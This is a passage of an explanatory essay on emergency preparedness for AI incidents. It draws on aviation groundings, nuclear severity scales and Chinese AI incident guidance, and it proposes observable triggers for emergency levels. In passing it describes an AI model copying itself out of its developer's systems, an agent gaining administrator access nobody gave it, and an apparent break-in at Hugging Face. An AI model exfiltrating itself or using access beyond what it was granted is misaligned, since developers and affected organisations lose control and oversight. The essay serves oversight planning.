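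The other countries' decisions made the American position harder to defend, which supports giving more than one authority the power to stop a dangerous AI model. Independent authorities may also allow operations to resume at different times. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, while Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### Severity scales for AI

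AI preparedness researchers seem most interested in the severity scale. Mengesha says the International Atomic Energy Agency's incident categories let organisations understand one another quickly in a crisis, without having to negotiate what words mean. He also admires the World Health Organization's compulsory, time-limited alerts and the American practice of assigning a lead agency to each critical industry.

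Rating an event on a scale can still be slow, though. Japanese officials rated Fukushima 4 on the International Atomic Energy Agency's seven-point scale on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April. That scale is mainly for telling the public how serious an event is. The American emergency classes work faster because each one is tied to instrument readings and telephone calls.

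China has taken steps towards a severity scale for AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidance from September 2025 that sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidance uses the four phases of China's general emergency system: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. It also recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

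Zhang and colleagues still consider preparation for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped in China, where most measures address harmful content and ordinary security. Their own proposals concentrate on the first two phases and would have developers test for dangerous abilities and commit to safeguards in advance. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An emergency stop is closer to a fire escape, so their proposals would leave much of the work on emergency stops undone.

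### What is hard to copy

Mengesha thinks AI incidents fit into categories much less neatly than nuclear ones. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's systems and then do nothing further, or a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety procedures. AI incidents have no single measurement comparable to the pressure in a reactor building.

Developers could still base emergency levels on events that staff can observe, such as an agent gaining administrator access that nobody gave it, or reaching a computer outside the company. The first of these thresholds would have required OpenAI's responders to declare an incident six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. That judgment benefits from hindsight, and a company would need to test such thresholds on old records to see how often they raised false alarms. They also wouldn't catch events that monitoring misses.

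Location is a bigger difference. A large nuclear plant usually has an emergency planning zone about 10 miles in radius, so its staff know years in advance which officials to call. An AI agent can harm an organisation in any country, and the developer may not know which organisation it is. Aircraft move, but they normally broadcast their identity and position. Controllers lost track of American 77 after the hijackers switched that signal off. An AI agent attacking a third party's server may never have sent an identifying signal at all.

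Reactors and airliners also have licensed operators, whom a regulator can disqualify. Nobody needs a licence to supervise a frontier model or to connect an agent to a company's mailbox. A government could require a qualified duty officer at each large developer, but that wouldn't cover the thousands of businesses that run their own agents.

Nuclear operators and air traffic controllers also had decades to build up their routines and mutual trust. Mengesha argues that with AI, there may be too little time between a warning and severe harm to learn this way, so emergency arrangements have to work before people agree on which dangers to expect. This is a good reason for developers to start with measures that don't depend on predicting the danger, such as naming a duty officer and testing the emergency line every month.
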